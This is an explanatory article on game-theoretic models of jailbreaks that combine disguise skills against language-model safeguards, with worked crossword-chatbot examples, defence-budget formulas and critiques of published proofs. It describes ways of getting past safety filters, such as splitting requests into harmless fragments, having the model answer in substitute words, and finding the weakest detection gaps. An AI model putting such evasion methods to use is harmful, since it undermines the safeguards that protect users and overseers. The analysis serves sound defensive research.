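# Game-theoretic models of attacks that combine skills, and when defenders can keep up

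## AI safeguards, attack skills and two-player games

Developers fit AI systems with safeguards meant to prevent harm, and some users try to get around them. A common method is to disguise a forbidden request, for example as a poem, a hypothetical case, or both. Because disguises can be combined, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of disguises. Researchers have begun to model this contest with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Their models give conditions for when a defender with limited resources can hold off attackers and when the defender falls steadily behind.

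### Language models and their safeguards

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a text response to a user's written prompt. An AI agent combines such a model with tools, so that it can create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as using prompts that bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content.

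Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from an enormous number of examples, some of them dangerous. In post-training, people demonstrate and rate responses, and the training procedure makes the preferred kind more likely, including refusals of requests for help with a crime. This tendency to refuse can fail on requests that look unlike the training examples. Adversarial training addresses this weakness by constructing attacks and training the model to handle them. But developers need specific examples of failure to train on, and Bengio and colleagues describe the outcome as a game of "cat and mouse", in which developers fix known weaknesses while adversaries look for new ones. One crowdsourcing effort they cite gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

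Conventional refusal training also teaches a model to either comply or refuse according to what the user seems to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls this approach brittle and replaces it with training that rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. Judging the output instead of the user's apparent intent matters for disguised requests, which work first by misleading the model about what the user wants.

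A prompt filter is a model separate from the main one, and often smaller, that scores each incoming request and blocks it if the score is too high. A response filter does the same to the answer while the main model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) paired the two and trained them on artificial examples generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two ways to get past this pair. Attackers split a request into harmless-looking fragments, which left the prompt filter little to detect, or had the main model answer in substitute words that meant nothing without the question. The remedy was a single filter that scores the response together with its prompt. When people were offered bounties to attack both systems, they achieved about 19 serious breaches per million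 queries against the old system and about 9 against the new one. These rates come from only 13 and 2 breaches, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The 2025 filters increased compute use by 23% and blocked 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and the joint filter used about 50% more compute than its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute required more than fortyfold, mainly by running a lightweight check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first check flagged. The share of traffic blocked fell to 0.05%. Filtering still takes some compute, and someone has to set the threshold between letting attacks through and turning honest users away. These limits motivate the idea of a defence budget, written *c*, which is the total effort a defender can spread over everything there is to guard against.

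Developers stack these measures, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. In September 2026 OpenAI described its own stack against cyber abuse as trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and detection and disruption after the fact. OpenAI also reported that its GPT-6 Astra model handled unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model while refusing fewer harmless ones. Developers have to trade these two goals off against each other in every such stack.

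### Skills, intents and combinations

Most of the vocabulary for the attacker's side comes from *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An intent is the goal the attacker pursues and the defender tries to recognise. A skill is an elementary technique for presenting the intent, and a combination is a set of *k* skills used together in one attack.

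As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot that helps readers with the crossword but must not give away answers. A reader wants the answer to 14 across, which is "lighthouse". Getting that answer is the intent. If the reader asks for a short poem whose images stand for the answer without naming it, the request combines two skills, metaphor and verse. A filter that looks for the word "lighthouse" will miss the reply. A filter trained separately on suspicious poems and suspicious metaphors may or may not catch the combination.

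In the model of Wu and colleagues, the attacker first draws an intent, picks a combination of skills to disguise it and writes the prompt. The language model then responds, and a filter with access to both prompt and response accepts or rejects the exchange. The model represents all the safeguards together by a detection rate for each pairing of intent and combination, which is the probability that the defence stops that intent in that disguise. In the simplest version, the attacker scores one for getting through and nothing otherwise. This overstates the attacker's success when a heavy disguise also garbles the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested a language model on graduate-level science questions under two such disguises, and its accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

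Counting the combinations is school mathematics. With ten skills there are 10 singles. For pairs there are ten choices of one skill and nine of another, halved because order does not matter, which makes 45. Triples come to 10 × 9 × 8 divided by the 6 possible orders, or 120. In general the number of combinations of *k* skills out of *n* is

$$N=\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

and for a fixed *k* it grows roughly as the *k*-th power of *n*.

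| Skills available | Singles | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

The defender's list is even longer because each combination can be used for any intent, so 45 pairs and 100 intents make 4,500 cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, the conference version, concludes in its plain-language summary that attackers can often create many more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor.

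With ten skills, the number of possible combinations peaks at 252 for attacks that use five skills and falls to one for attacks that use all ten, so sustained growth requires new skills, not just more skills per attack. The counts also treat all combinations as different, even when their skills are similar. The ten skills that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments include both "poem" and "haiku", and a defence that works against one is presumably easier to adapt to the other.

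### A game with two rows and two columns

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of options for each, and a payoff for every pairing of options. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so one number per pairing is enough. Here that number is the attacker's chance of success. In the crossword case, the reader chooses between a metaphor and a poem, and the newspaper chooses between a filter tuned against metaphors and one tuned against poems. The figures here are invented.

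| | Reader uses a metaphor | Reader uses a poem |
|---|---|---|
| Filter tuned against metaphors | 20% | 80% |
| Filter tuned against poems | 60% | 40% |

A best response is the option that does best against a given choice by the other side. The reader's best response to the metaphor filter is a poem, which works 80% of the time, and the best response to the poem filter is a metaphor, which works 60% of the time. The newspaper's best response to each disguise is the filter made for it. So in every cell of the table, one side could have done better by choosing differently.

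It therefore matters who goes first. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before choosing. If the newspaper has to commit first to one filter, its best choice is the filter against poems, and the reader succeeds 60% of the time. If the reader has to commit first, the best choice is a poem, which succeeds 40% of the time.

That advantage disappears once both sides may randomise. Let the newspaper send each request to a filter drawn at random, the metaphor filter a quarter of the time and the poem filter otherwise. A metaphor now succeeds 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50% of the time, and a poem 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50%. Any other proportions would push one of the two above 50%. The reader, for their part, can secure 50% against either filter by tossing a fair coin between metaphor and poem. Writing *J* for the attacker's expected success, *q* for the defender's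 mix and *p* for the attacker's,

$$\min_{q}\max_{p} J(q,p)=\max_{p}\min_{q} J(q,p)=50\%$$

The left-hand side is the minimax value, the lowest limit the defender can put on the attacker's payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, when each side has a finite set of options, this equals the highest payoff the attacker can guarantee. This shared value is called the game value.

In a zero-sum game, a defender therefore loses nothing by announcing the right mix in advance. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a mix from drawing one option at random and letting the other side see the draw. If the newspaper draws a filter once, with the same odds as before, and leaves it running, readers will find out which one they face, and their success will average 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65%. That is worse for the newspaper than simply installing the poem filter.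 An AI company is in much the same position if it releases one fixed filter that anybody can probe.

Real contests over safeguards are not quite zero-sum, because a wrongful refusal hurts the defender without helping the attacker. If only the attacker's success counted, the perfect defence would be a chatbot that refuses everything. Wu and colleagues keep the convenient zero-sum payoff but limit the defender's total effort to represent training costs, running costs and lost usefulness. The defender first commits to how it will divide this effort. The attacker then plays a best response, choosing the combination of skills with the lowest detection rate.

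### Three meanings of "combining"

An attacker who "combines" things may be doing any of three quite different jobs, and the mathematics differs for each.

In the crossword case, the attacker chooses among many disguises. This tends to favour attackers, because they need only one gap while the defender has to cover every combination. If a filter stops 44 of the 45 pairs 99% of the time and the last pair half the time, an attacker who knows the weak pair succeeds half the time, however well the filter handles the other 44.

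Other attacks chain steps, as when an attacker breaks into one machine, finds a password there and uses it on the next. A chain can favour defenders, because reliably blocking any one step stops the attack. An attack with ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds in only about 35% of attempts, provided that the steps fail independently and the attacker cannot retry a failed step.

Some capabilities, or things an agent can do, are harmful only in combination. Suppose one agent can read a firm's private files but can't communicate with anyone outside, and another can send messages anywhere but can't open the files. Together, they can leak the files. Checking each agent separately misses this risk because neither can cause the leak alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point with three capabilities, two that are safe separately and a forbidden third that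 they produce together. The counterexample is deliberately small, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades.

A single attack can have all three structures. Bengio and colleagues list a jailbreak in which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. The attacker needs every answer, as in a chain. Each answer is harmless alone, as with joined capabilities, and the attacker can disguise each question in any number of ways. Whether the attacker has the advantage depends on which structure dominates, so a result about one structure does not carry over to the others without further argument.

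### What it means to keep up

Let ε be the highest level of attacker success that the defender will tolerate, and let *V*(*n*) be the game value when the attacker can draw on *n* skills and both sides play optimally. The defender keeps up if *V*(*n*) stays at or below ε however large *n* becomes. The definition must also specify the number of attempts, because an attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

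Any defender could keep up with unlimited resources, so the question is how much the defender's budget, reach or speed must grow as the number of skills increases to keep the attacker's success below ε. Budget is the total effort *c*. Reach is how much effort against one combination of skills also protects against others, which the formal models call transfer. Speed is how quickly the defender finds and repairs weaknesses compared with how quickly attackers find and use them.

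If attacks use pairs of skills and the number of skills rises from 10 to 100, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 4,950. A defender who has to work on every pair separately then needs 110 times the original budget. If work on each skill carried over in full to every pair containing it, ten times the budget would be enough.

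## A fixed defence budget against a free choice of combination

In the simplest form of the game that Wu and colleagues published in 2026, the defender must spend effort on each combination separately, because effort against one gives no protection against any other. The attacker can choose among the combinations without any effort. The game has an exact solution short enough to derive in full, and the derivation shows which assumptions produce the attacker's advantage.

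### The rules

Picture the defence as a table with one row for each of *M* intents and one column for each of *N* combinations. The cell for intent *i* and combination *s* holds a detection rate $d_{i,s}$ between 0 and 1. The defender fills in the table first, and the rates may not add up to more than the budget:

$$\sum_{i,s} d_{i,s}\le c$$

One unit of budget therefore buys perfect detection in one cell, or a 10% detection rate in ten cells. The attacker sees the finished table. Chance then deals the attacker an intent, with probability $p_i$ for intent *i*, and the attacker picks a combination to disguise it. Getting through scores 1 and getting caught scores 0. If $x_{i,s}$ is the probability that the attacker uses combination *s* for intent *i*, the expected score is

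$$J=1-\sum_i p_i\sum_s x_{i,s}\,d_{i,s}$$

The newspaper's crossword chatbot is again the example, with invented figures. Of the readers who try to cheat, half want the answer to one clue, 30% want the whole grid and 20% want tomorrow's puzzle. They have ten skills to choose from, and the newspaper has a budget of 2. If readers use one skill at a time, the table has 30 cells, and the newspaper can guard two of them perfectly. This small budget explains much of why the numbers below are so bleak.

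The meaning of the budget has changed between versions of the work. In the earliest version, *Concealment of Intent*, Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025) took *c* to be the limited capacity of the filtering network, defined as the sum of the detection rates. The 2026 paper separates a defender's effort from the detection rate it produces, which allows for transfer. Without transfer, effort and detection rate are equal.

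### What the rules assume

The rules contain a good many simplifications, and they don't all favour the same side.

The general payoff gives each intent a weight for how much it matters to the attacker, and each answer a score for how well it serves the intent. Wu and colleagues then set every answer's score to 1 and fold the weights into the intent probabilities, so every success counts the same. A "likely" intent in this game is therefore one with a large share of the total stakes, which can include a rare but valuable goal. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender has to weight the intents in the same proportions as the attacker.

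Several of the model's assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker knows every detection rate exactly, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate the rates by probing, which takes time and may attract attention. All *N* combinations suit every intent equally well, and heavy disguise doesn't degrade the answer. Other assumptions limit the attacker, who makes only one attempt and can't swap a well-guarded goal for a poorly guarded one, because intents are assigned at random in fixed proportions.

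Each unit of the defender's effort raises detection by the same amount in any cell until the rate reaches 1, although in practice the last few per cent are often the hardest to get. The defender also knows how often each intent turns up. Work on one intent doesn't protect against any other, even in the version of the game with transfer, where protection spreads only along a row. The game leaves out honest users, so false alarms matter only through the budget. The language model and the attacker's way of writing prompts stay fixed throughout.

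Wu knows about most of these gaps. In an interview with the University of Illinois, reported by Smith (2026) in *Player One*, he said he would next like to study how a defence generalises across related skills, what changes when attackers combine many of them, and how to account for false positives, usefulness and the computing power required.

### Deriving the value

The attacker's best response is the combination with the lowest detection rate in the row for their intent. Call that rate the floor of the row, $m_i$. The attacker's expected success is then

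$$1-\sum_i p_i\,m_i,\qquad m_i=\min_s d_{i,s}$$

Only the floors matter, so any effort that lifts a cell above the floor of its row is wasted. The cheapest way to reach a floor of $m_i$ is to set all *N* cells in the row to exactly that rate, which costs $N m_i$. The defender no longer has to think about *N* × *M* cells, just about *M* floors:

$$\max\ \sum_i p_i\,m_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad N\sum_i m_i\le c,\quad 0\le m_i\le 1$$

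A unit of budget spread over the row for intent *i* raises the floor by 1/*N* and so stops a share $p_i/N$ of all attempts. In the crossword case with single skills, a unit spent on readers who want one answer stops 5% of all attempts. The same unit stops 3% if the newspaper spends it on the whole grid, and 2% if it goes on tomorrow's puzzle. These returns do not fall as spending rises, so if the first unit belongs on the likeliest intent, the next one does too. As long as *c* is no larger than *N*, the whole budget goes there, and the value of the game is

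$$V=1-\frac{c}{N}\,\max_i p_i$$

With a budget of 2 and a largest probability of 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/*N*.

| Skills per attack | Combinations (*N*) | Detection rate on the guarded intent | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 45 | 4.4% | 0.978 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.7% | 0.992 |

This calculation had the defender move first. To check that the result is an equilibrium, we can let the attacker move first and announce that they will choose each of the *N* combinations with equal probability, whatever their intent. A unit of budget in any cell of row *i* then stops $p_i/N$ of all attempts, so no table within the budget can stop more than $(c/N)\max_i p_i$. The attacker can therefore guarantee the same value that the defender can hold them to, and the order of moves makes no difference. The defender also gains nothing by choosing at random among several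 tables, because the average of tables within the budget is also within the budget.

The even mix also matters for the intents that the newspaper leaves unguarded. If every reader who wanted the whole grid asked for it as a haiku, one unit of budget in that cell would stop 30% of all attempts. When those readers spread evenly over ten skills, the same unit stops only 3%. The attacker's free choice of combination therefore reduces the share of attempts that a unit of budget can stop by a factor of *N*, here ten.

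### Why the defender abandons most intents

The newspaper's optimal policy puts a weak guard on requests for single answers and none on requests for the whole grid or tomorrow's puzzle, which make up half of the attempts. It is hard to imagine a company running its safeguards like this. Giving more weight to serious harms wouldn't change the pattern, because the probabilities already include these weights. Different weights would only change which intent gets the whole defence budget.

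The assumption mostly responsible is that attackers never change their goals in response to the defence. Suppose they could choose the intent as well as the combination, and valued all intents equally. They would then look for the weakest cell in the entire table, and the defender would have to spread the budget evenly over all *N* × *M* cells. The value becomes

$$V=1-\frac{c}{N\,M}$$

or 0.933 in the example with single skills. The abandoned rows disappear, and the attacker does better than before.

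Wu and colleagues reach the same expression by asking which distribution of intents is worst for the defender. It is the uniform distribution, in which every intent has probability 1/*M*. This makes the probability of the most likely intent as low as possible, so the defender gains least by concentrating on it. In the 2025 version, they add that a uniform distribution may not be feasible, because some intents are worth more to attackers than others. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A reader who wants tomorrow's puzzle will not settle for today's, but over a few months a chatbot that freely gives away whole grids will attract more people who want them.

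### The mistake in the 2025 formula

*Concealment of Intent* gives a different value for the same game, with the sum of the squared intent probabilities where the largest probability should be:

$$1-\frac{c}{N}\sum_i p_i^2$$

It comes with a different policy, in which the defender divides the budget among the intents in proportion to their probabilities. For the crossword chatbot with single skills, the newspaper detects 10% of requests for one answer, 6% of requests for the whole grid and 4% of requests for tomorrow's puzzle. It therefore stops 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 7.6% of attempts, and readers succeed with probability 0.924.

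This can't be an equilibrium, because the newspaper can do better by changing only its own strategy. If it moves the whole budget to the most likely intent, it stops 10% of attempts and readers' success falls to 0.90, even when they respond as well as they can.

The mistake is in one line of the proof. Wu and colleagues write $q_i$ for the share of the budget that goes to intent *i*, correctly reduce the problem to maximising $\sum_i p_i q_i$, and then state that the maximum lies at $q_i=p_i$. That would be right if the sum of the squares of the shares were fixed at $\sum_i p_i^2$. But the shares must add up to 1, so $\sum_i p_i q_i$ is a weighted average of the probabilities, which is largest when all the weight is on the largest probability.

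The sum of squares is such a weighted average, with the probabilities as their own weights, so it cannot exceed the largest probability. The 2025 formula therefore either gives the right value or overstates the attacker's success. It is right when all intents are equally likely. It can be far off when one intent is much more likely than each of many others. With one intent at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01 each, the sum of squares is 0.255, so the formula puts the defence's success at about half of what it can achieve. Both formulas depend on *N* in the same way, so the error does not change the qualitative conclusion about growing numbers of combinations.

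By May 2026 Wu and colleagues had replaced the sum of squares with the largest probability. Their proof for uniform intents still adds up squares, but this does not affect the result because both expressions equal 1/*M* in that case. The version accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning has a new title, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*. Its abstract matches the May text almost word for word, listing the same results and mentioning no further change to the equilibrium.

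### Larger budgets

The closed formula holds only while *c* is at most *N*. Above that, it would require detection rates above 1, and with single skills and a budget of 30 it would give the attacker a success rate of minus 50%. The argument about returns still holds. Covering one intent completely takes *N* units of the budget. Once the most likely intent has a detection rate of 1 in every cell, further effort there is useless, and the next unit should go to the second most likely intent.

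This is the continuous knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with whatever is worth most per kilogram, then with the next most valuable material, and may take a fraction of the last one. Number the intents from the likeliest down, and let *m* be the number that the budget covers completely, which is *c*/*N* rounded down. For budgets below *N* × *M*,

$$V=1-\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j-\left(\frac{c}{N}-m\right)p_{m+1}$$

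and from *N* × *M* upwards the value is zero. The attacker's even mix still guarantees this value, by the same reasoning as before. For the crossword chatbot, the formula gives these success rates:

| Budget (*c*) | Single skills | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.958 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.813 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.500 |
| 360 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

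The budget affects the outcome only through the ratio *c*/*N*, which gives an exact condition for keeping up. Suppose the newspaper will tolerate a success rate of 5%. It must cover the two most likely intents completely and the third at a rate of 75%, which requires a budget of 2.75 × *N*. This is 27.5 units for single skills, about 124 for pairs and 330 for triples. If readers' stock of skills grew from 10 to 100, pairs would need about 13,600 units. A different mix of intents would change the factor of 2.75, but as long as the mix and the tolerated success rate stay the same, the budget has to grow in proportion to the number of combinations.

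Even this condition is too weak if attackers can try again. A reader who wants tomorrow's puzzle is detected 75% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%, and overall success rises from 5% to about 19%. Retries don't help with the two intents that the newspaper covers completely. A defender facing patient attackers gets very little from partial coverage and has to budget for close to the full *N* × *M*.

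### More skills per attack, or more skills

Wu and colleagues conclude that attackers can improve their results by acquiring more skills or by combining more skills in each attack. The formula fully supports the first claim. Each new skill adds combinations, and with enough of them the attacker's success against a fixed budget approaches certainty.

Mixing more skills into each attack helps only up to a point. Moving from *k* to *k* + 1 skills per attack, with *n* skills in stock, multiplies the number of combinations by

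$$\frac{n-k}{k+1}$$

With ten skills, the step from singles to pairs multiplies *N* by 4.5. The step from four skills to five multiplies it by just 1.2, and after that the factor drops below 1. In the crossword example the attacker's success follows the number of combinations up and back down:

| Skills per attack | Combinations | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.900 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.978 |
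| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.992 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.200 |

The last row follows from the rules, although it looks absurd. If every attack must use all ten skills, there is only one combination, and the newspaper can devote its two units to detecting that combination perfectly for the two most likely intents. Only the 20% of readers who want tomorrow's puzzle get through.

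Attackers would not restrict themselves to exactly *k* skills. If they can use any number from one to ten, they have 1,023 combinations, and their success against a budget of 2 rises to 0.999. Treating *k* as a maximum removes the decline after the peak, but ten skills still allow only 1,023 combinations. A defender with a budget large enough to cover 1,023 columns in every row would stop every attack until attackers found new skills.

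The claim is safer when the stock of skills is large and *k* is small. With 100 skills, going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of combinations by almost 33. The number peaks at 50 skills per attack, but a disguise that used far fewer skills would already leave nothing useful in the answer.

### Fixed tricks and automated searches

Many known jailbreaks don't choose among combinations in the way the game describes. Some use the same template for every request, such as a fixed role-play. Others start with one attempt and have a program repeatedly revise it based on the responses. Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that neither kind can beat the best-response attacker, for any division of the budget and any pattern of transfer.

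The proof relies only on the fact that an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. An attacker with a fixed trick faces the detection rate in that trick's column, which is at least the floor of the row. An attacker who searches ends up with a distribution over the columns that depends on the feedback, and faces a weighted average of their rates, which is also at least the floor.

How much an attacker gains from the best response depends on how uneven the defence is. Suppose the newspaper spends both its units on perfect detection of metaphors and poems from readers who want a single answer. Taking all three intents together, a reader who always uses metaphors succeeds half the time, one who picks a skill at random succeeds 90% of the time, and one who has found the gaps always succeeds. If the newspaper instead spreads the two units evenly along the row for readers who want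 a single answer, all three succeed 90% of the time. Knowing the table therefore gives a reader no advantage against an optimal defence in this game, but probing helps in practice because real defences are uneven.

The theorem also compares only attackers who draw on the same list of skills, one of whom knows where the weakest cell is. It doesn't cover a search that finds a technique missing from the list, and a real attacker can only estimate where the weak points are. In Wu and colleagues' tests on language models, an automated search did marginally better than their practical version of the best response on one of four models.

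### What the simulation can confirm

Wu and colleagues checked the 2026 solution numerically by simulating a game with six intents, 30 combinations and a budget of 10. The defender started with a random table. At each of 12,000 steps, the attacker found the weakest cells in every row. The defender then shifted a little effort towards them, more for likelier intents, and trimmed the table back to the budget. From every random start, the attacker's success fell steadily towards the predicted value. Almost the entire budget ended up in the row of the likeliest intent, spread evenly, and the gap between that row's two weakest cells shrank to nearly nothing. When Wu and colleagues kept the budget at 10 and varied the number of combinations from 10 to 80, the attacker's success rose with the number of combinations, along the predicted curve.

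This is good evidence that the algebra is right, and the simulation would have exposed the 2025 mistake. If the simulated defender started from the proportional split in the crossword example, its first update would move effort from the whole grid and tomorrow's puzzle to single answers. The simulation doesn't test budgets above the number of combinations.

The simulation also contains no language model, filter or prompts. The program sets detection equal to effort and gives the defender the intent probabilities and the location of the weakest cells. A simulation built from the model's assumptions would converge to the model's solution whether or not those assumptions hold for any real safeguard.

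The number of combinations is also one of those inputs, and outside a simulation someone has to decide what counts as a separate skill. If "poem" and "haiku" are merged into one skill, the crossword attacker's success with single skills drops from 0.900 to 0.889. If each of the ten original skills is instead split into two near-duplicates, it rises to 0.950. The available techniques are the same in both cases, so without transfer, the value of the game depends partly on how finely the skills are divided.

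## Defences that carry over to other combinations

Splitting each skill into two near-duplicates helped the crossword attacker only because the game without transfer treats a poem and a haiku as unrelated problems. Wu and colleagues' general version (2026) lets work on one carry over to the other. Whether the defender can keep up then depends on how far each piece of work carries over.

### The transfer matrix

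Let $r_{i,t}$ be the effort that the defender spends on intent *i* and combination *t*. The transfer matrix *T* has an entry $T_{t\to s}$ for every ordered pair of combinations, which gives the protection against *s* that one unit of effort against *t* provides. Protection from different sources adds up until the detection rate reaches 1:

$$d_{i,s}=\min\Big\{1,\ \sum_t T_{t\to s}\,r_{i,t}\Big\}$$

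The budget now limits total effort instead of total detection. The attacker still picks the weakest cell in the row, so the value of the game is

$$V(T)=1-\max_{r}\ \sum_i p_i\,\min_s d_{i,s}$$

For three single skills, a matrix with invented figures might look like this:

| Effort spent on | Protection against metaphors | Protection against poems | Protection against haikus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
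| Poems | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Haikus | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Transfer need not be symmetric. Here, work on poems helps more against haikus than the other way round.

Wu and colleagues leave the general value as a maximisation and solve it only for the case without transfer, but the solution is short. Let κ be the least effort that raises every cell in one row to a detection rate of 1. Protection is proportional to effort, so half of κ raises the whole row to 50%. No cheaper plan can do that, because doubling it would cover the row for less than κ. The defender therefore faces the same problem as in the game without transfer, with κ in place of *N*. For budgets up to κ,

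$$V=1-\frac{c}{\kappa}\,\max_i p_i$$

and larger budgets cover one intent after another, likeliest first, at a cost of κ each.

In the small matrix, metaphors need a full unit, while five-sixths of a unit on poems and a third of a unit on haikus cover both kinds of verse, so κ is about 2.17 instead of 3. If these were the readers' only skills, a budget of 2 would hold their success to 0.54, compared with 0.67 without transfer. The formula also handles near-duplicates. If ten skills become twenty but work on each one carries over fully to its near-duplicate, κ stays at 10. If all combinations fell into attack families, groups that a single repair can stop, κ would be the number of families.

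The idea is older than language models. In most early security games, a guard protects only the place where they stand. *Security games with protection externalities* (Gan, An and Vorobeychik, 2015) lets a guard protect neighbouring places too. *Defending with Shared Resources on a Network* (Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu, 2019) uses almost the same algebra as the transfer matrix. In its model, each district of a city is protected by its own police patrols plus a weighted share of its neighbours' patrols.

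One of their examples shows how always repairing the most serious open weakness can fail. Three districts lie in a row, each needs three units of protection, and patrols in one district count fully towards protecting its neighbours. Three units in the middle district protect the whole city, but a rule that keeps reinforcing the most valuable exposed district puts all three at one end and leaves the other end open.

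### How far each unit has to spread

Let *G* be the most protection that one unit of effort can give, summed over all combinations. In the matrix, this is the largest row total. Covering one intent completely takes *N* units of protection, one for each combination, and κ units of effort supply at most κ*G*. So κ is at least *N*/*G*, and

$$V\ \ge\ 1-\frac{c\,G}{N}\,\max_i p_i$$

To hold the attacker's success to ε, the defender therefore needs

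$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\max_i p_i}\cdot\frac{N}{c}$$

As attackers learn new skills, *G* has to grow in proportion to *N*/*c*. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because the protection may be in the wrong places. In the three-skill matrix, *G* is 1.8, which would allow a κ of 1.67, but the actual κ is 2.17 because work on verse doesn't protect against metaphors.

The mix of intents makes the requirement stricter for the newspaper. Holding readers' success to 5% takes a budget of 2.75 × *N* without transfer and 2.75 × κ with it. With a budget of 10, each unit must provide the equivalent of full protection against at least 12 of the 45 pairs that ten skills allow, or about 1,360 of the 4,950 pairs that 100 skills allow. A budget of 2 is too small with any amount of transfer. Effort never carries over from one intent to another in this game, so the newspaper would need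 2.75 units even if one unit covered every combination for one intent.

If each defence protects against a fixed number of similar combinations, say five, the required budget falls to a fifth but still grows in proportion to *N*. The defender does better if the number of combinations each defence covers grows with the attacker's stock of skills. Suppose that a unit of effort against one pair gives full protection against that pair and half protection against every pair that shares a skill with it. With ten skills, each pair shares a skill with 16 others, so *G* is 9 and κ is 5. With 100 skills, *G* is 99 and κ is 50. There are 110 times as many pairs, but the defender needs only ten times the budget.

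Real filters show some evidence of such transfer. Cunningham and colleagues found that their joint filter could often detect a request split into fragments once the main model began to answer. The model tended to reassemble the fragments in ways that resembled ciphers, which the filter had already learned to block. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, training models on combinations of basic skills also made them more robust to unseen attacks. Neither result shows whether *G* keeps pace with *N*, which the condition requires.

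### What "bounded transfer" leaves open

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues set out a more realistic game, which includes an assumption about how far protection can spread. Effort against a combination must give at least some minimum protection α against that same combination. The total protection that any combination receives, when the defender spends one unit on every combination, must not exceed a fixed number *L*:

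$$T_{s\to s}\ge\alpha>0,\qquad \sum_t T_{t\to s}\le L\quad\text{for every } s$$

They write that this excludes unrealistic "defend once, cover everything" outcomes. It doesn't, because the sum runs over what one combination receives and places no limit on what one defence gives out. Three combinations are enough to show this:

| Effort spent on | Protection against A | Protection against B | Protection against C |
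|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total received | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This matrix satisfies the assumption with α = 0.5 and *L* = 1.5, yet a single unit spent on A gives perfect detection for every combination. The same holds for any number of combinations. Each new column receives 1 from A and 0.5 from its own row, so *L* stays at 1.5 while *G* equals *N*. The newspaper could then cover its two most likely intents completely with a budget of 2, and readers' success would be 20% whether they had 45 pairs to choose from or 4,950.

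The assumption limits the average defence. If every column adds up to at most *L*, all the entries together add up to at most *L* × *N*, so the average row total is at most *L*. But a defender can choose a better row than the average if one is available. Ruling out a universal defence requires a limit on the row totals, which *G* measures. With a fixed *G*, the defender again needs a budget that grows with *N*.

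The gap doesn't invalidate any of the theorems. The only proof that cites the assumption uses it to show that total coverage is finite, which already follows from the cap of 1 on each detection rate. But because of the gap, the assumption can't support the claim that attackers keep their advantage under realistic transfer. To support that claim, it would have to specify how far the best available defence carries over to other combinations, which is an empirical question.

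### Defending against single skills

A defence in the game can cover more than one combination. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) describes each defence as a set of detection tools with a coverage rate for each possible target. A newspaper could likewise build one defence per skill, such as a metaphor detector and a poem detector, and test them against combinations.

Suppose first that recognising any one component is enough to stop an attack. An attacker who uses pairs then needs two undefended skills to get through, so the newspaper can leave one of the ten undefended. Nine defences cover all 45 pairs. Against triples it can leave two skills undefended, and eight defences cover all 120 combinations. In general, the number of defences required is

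$$n-k+1$$

for each intent. With 100 skills, 99 defences cover 4,950 pairs and 98 cover 161,700 triples.

These savings below *n* disappear if attackers may also use fewer skills, because someone who finds the one undefended skill can use it alone. The newspaper then needs all ten defences. It also needs all ten if it must recognise every component to stop an attack, since each skill appears in some combination. Ten is still far fewer than 45 or 120. But the two cases differ sharply once the detectors are imperfect. Suppose that each recognises its own skill 90% of the time, independently of the others:

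| Skills per attack | Detection if one recognised component is enough | Detection if every component must be recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |

In the first case, each extra skill makes an attacker more likely to be caught, so attackers do best with a simple disguise. In the second case, each extra skill is another way the attack may get past the filter.

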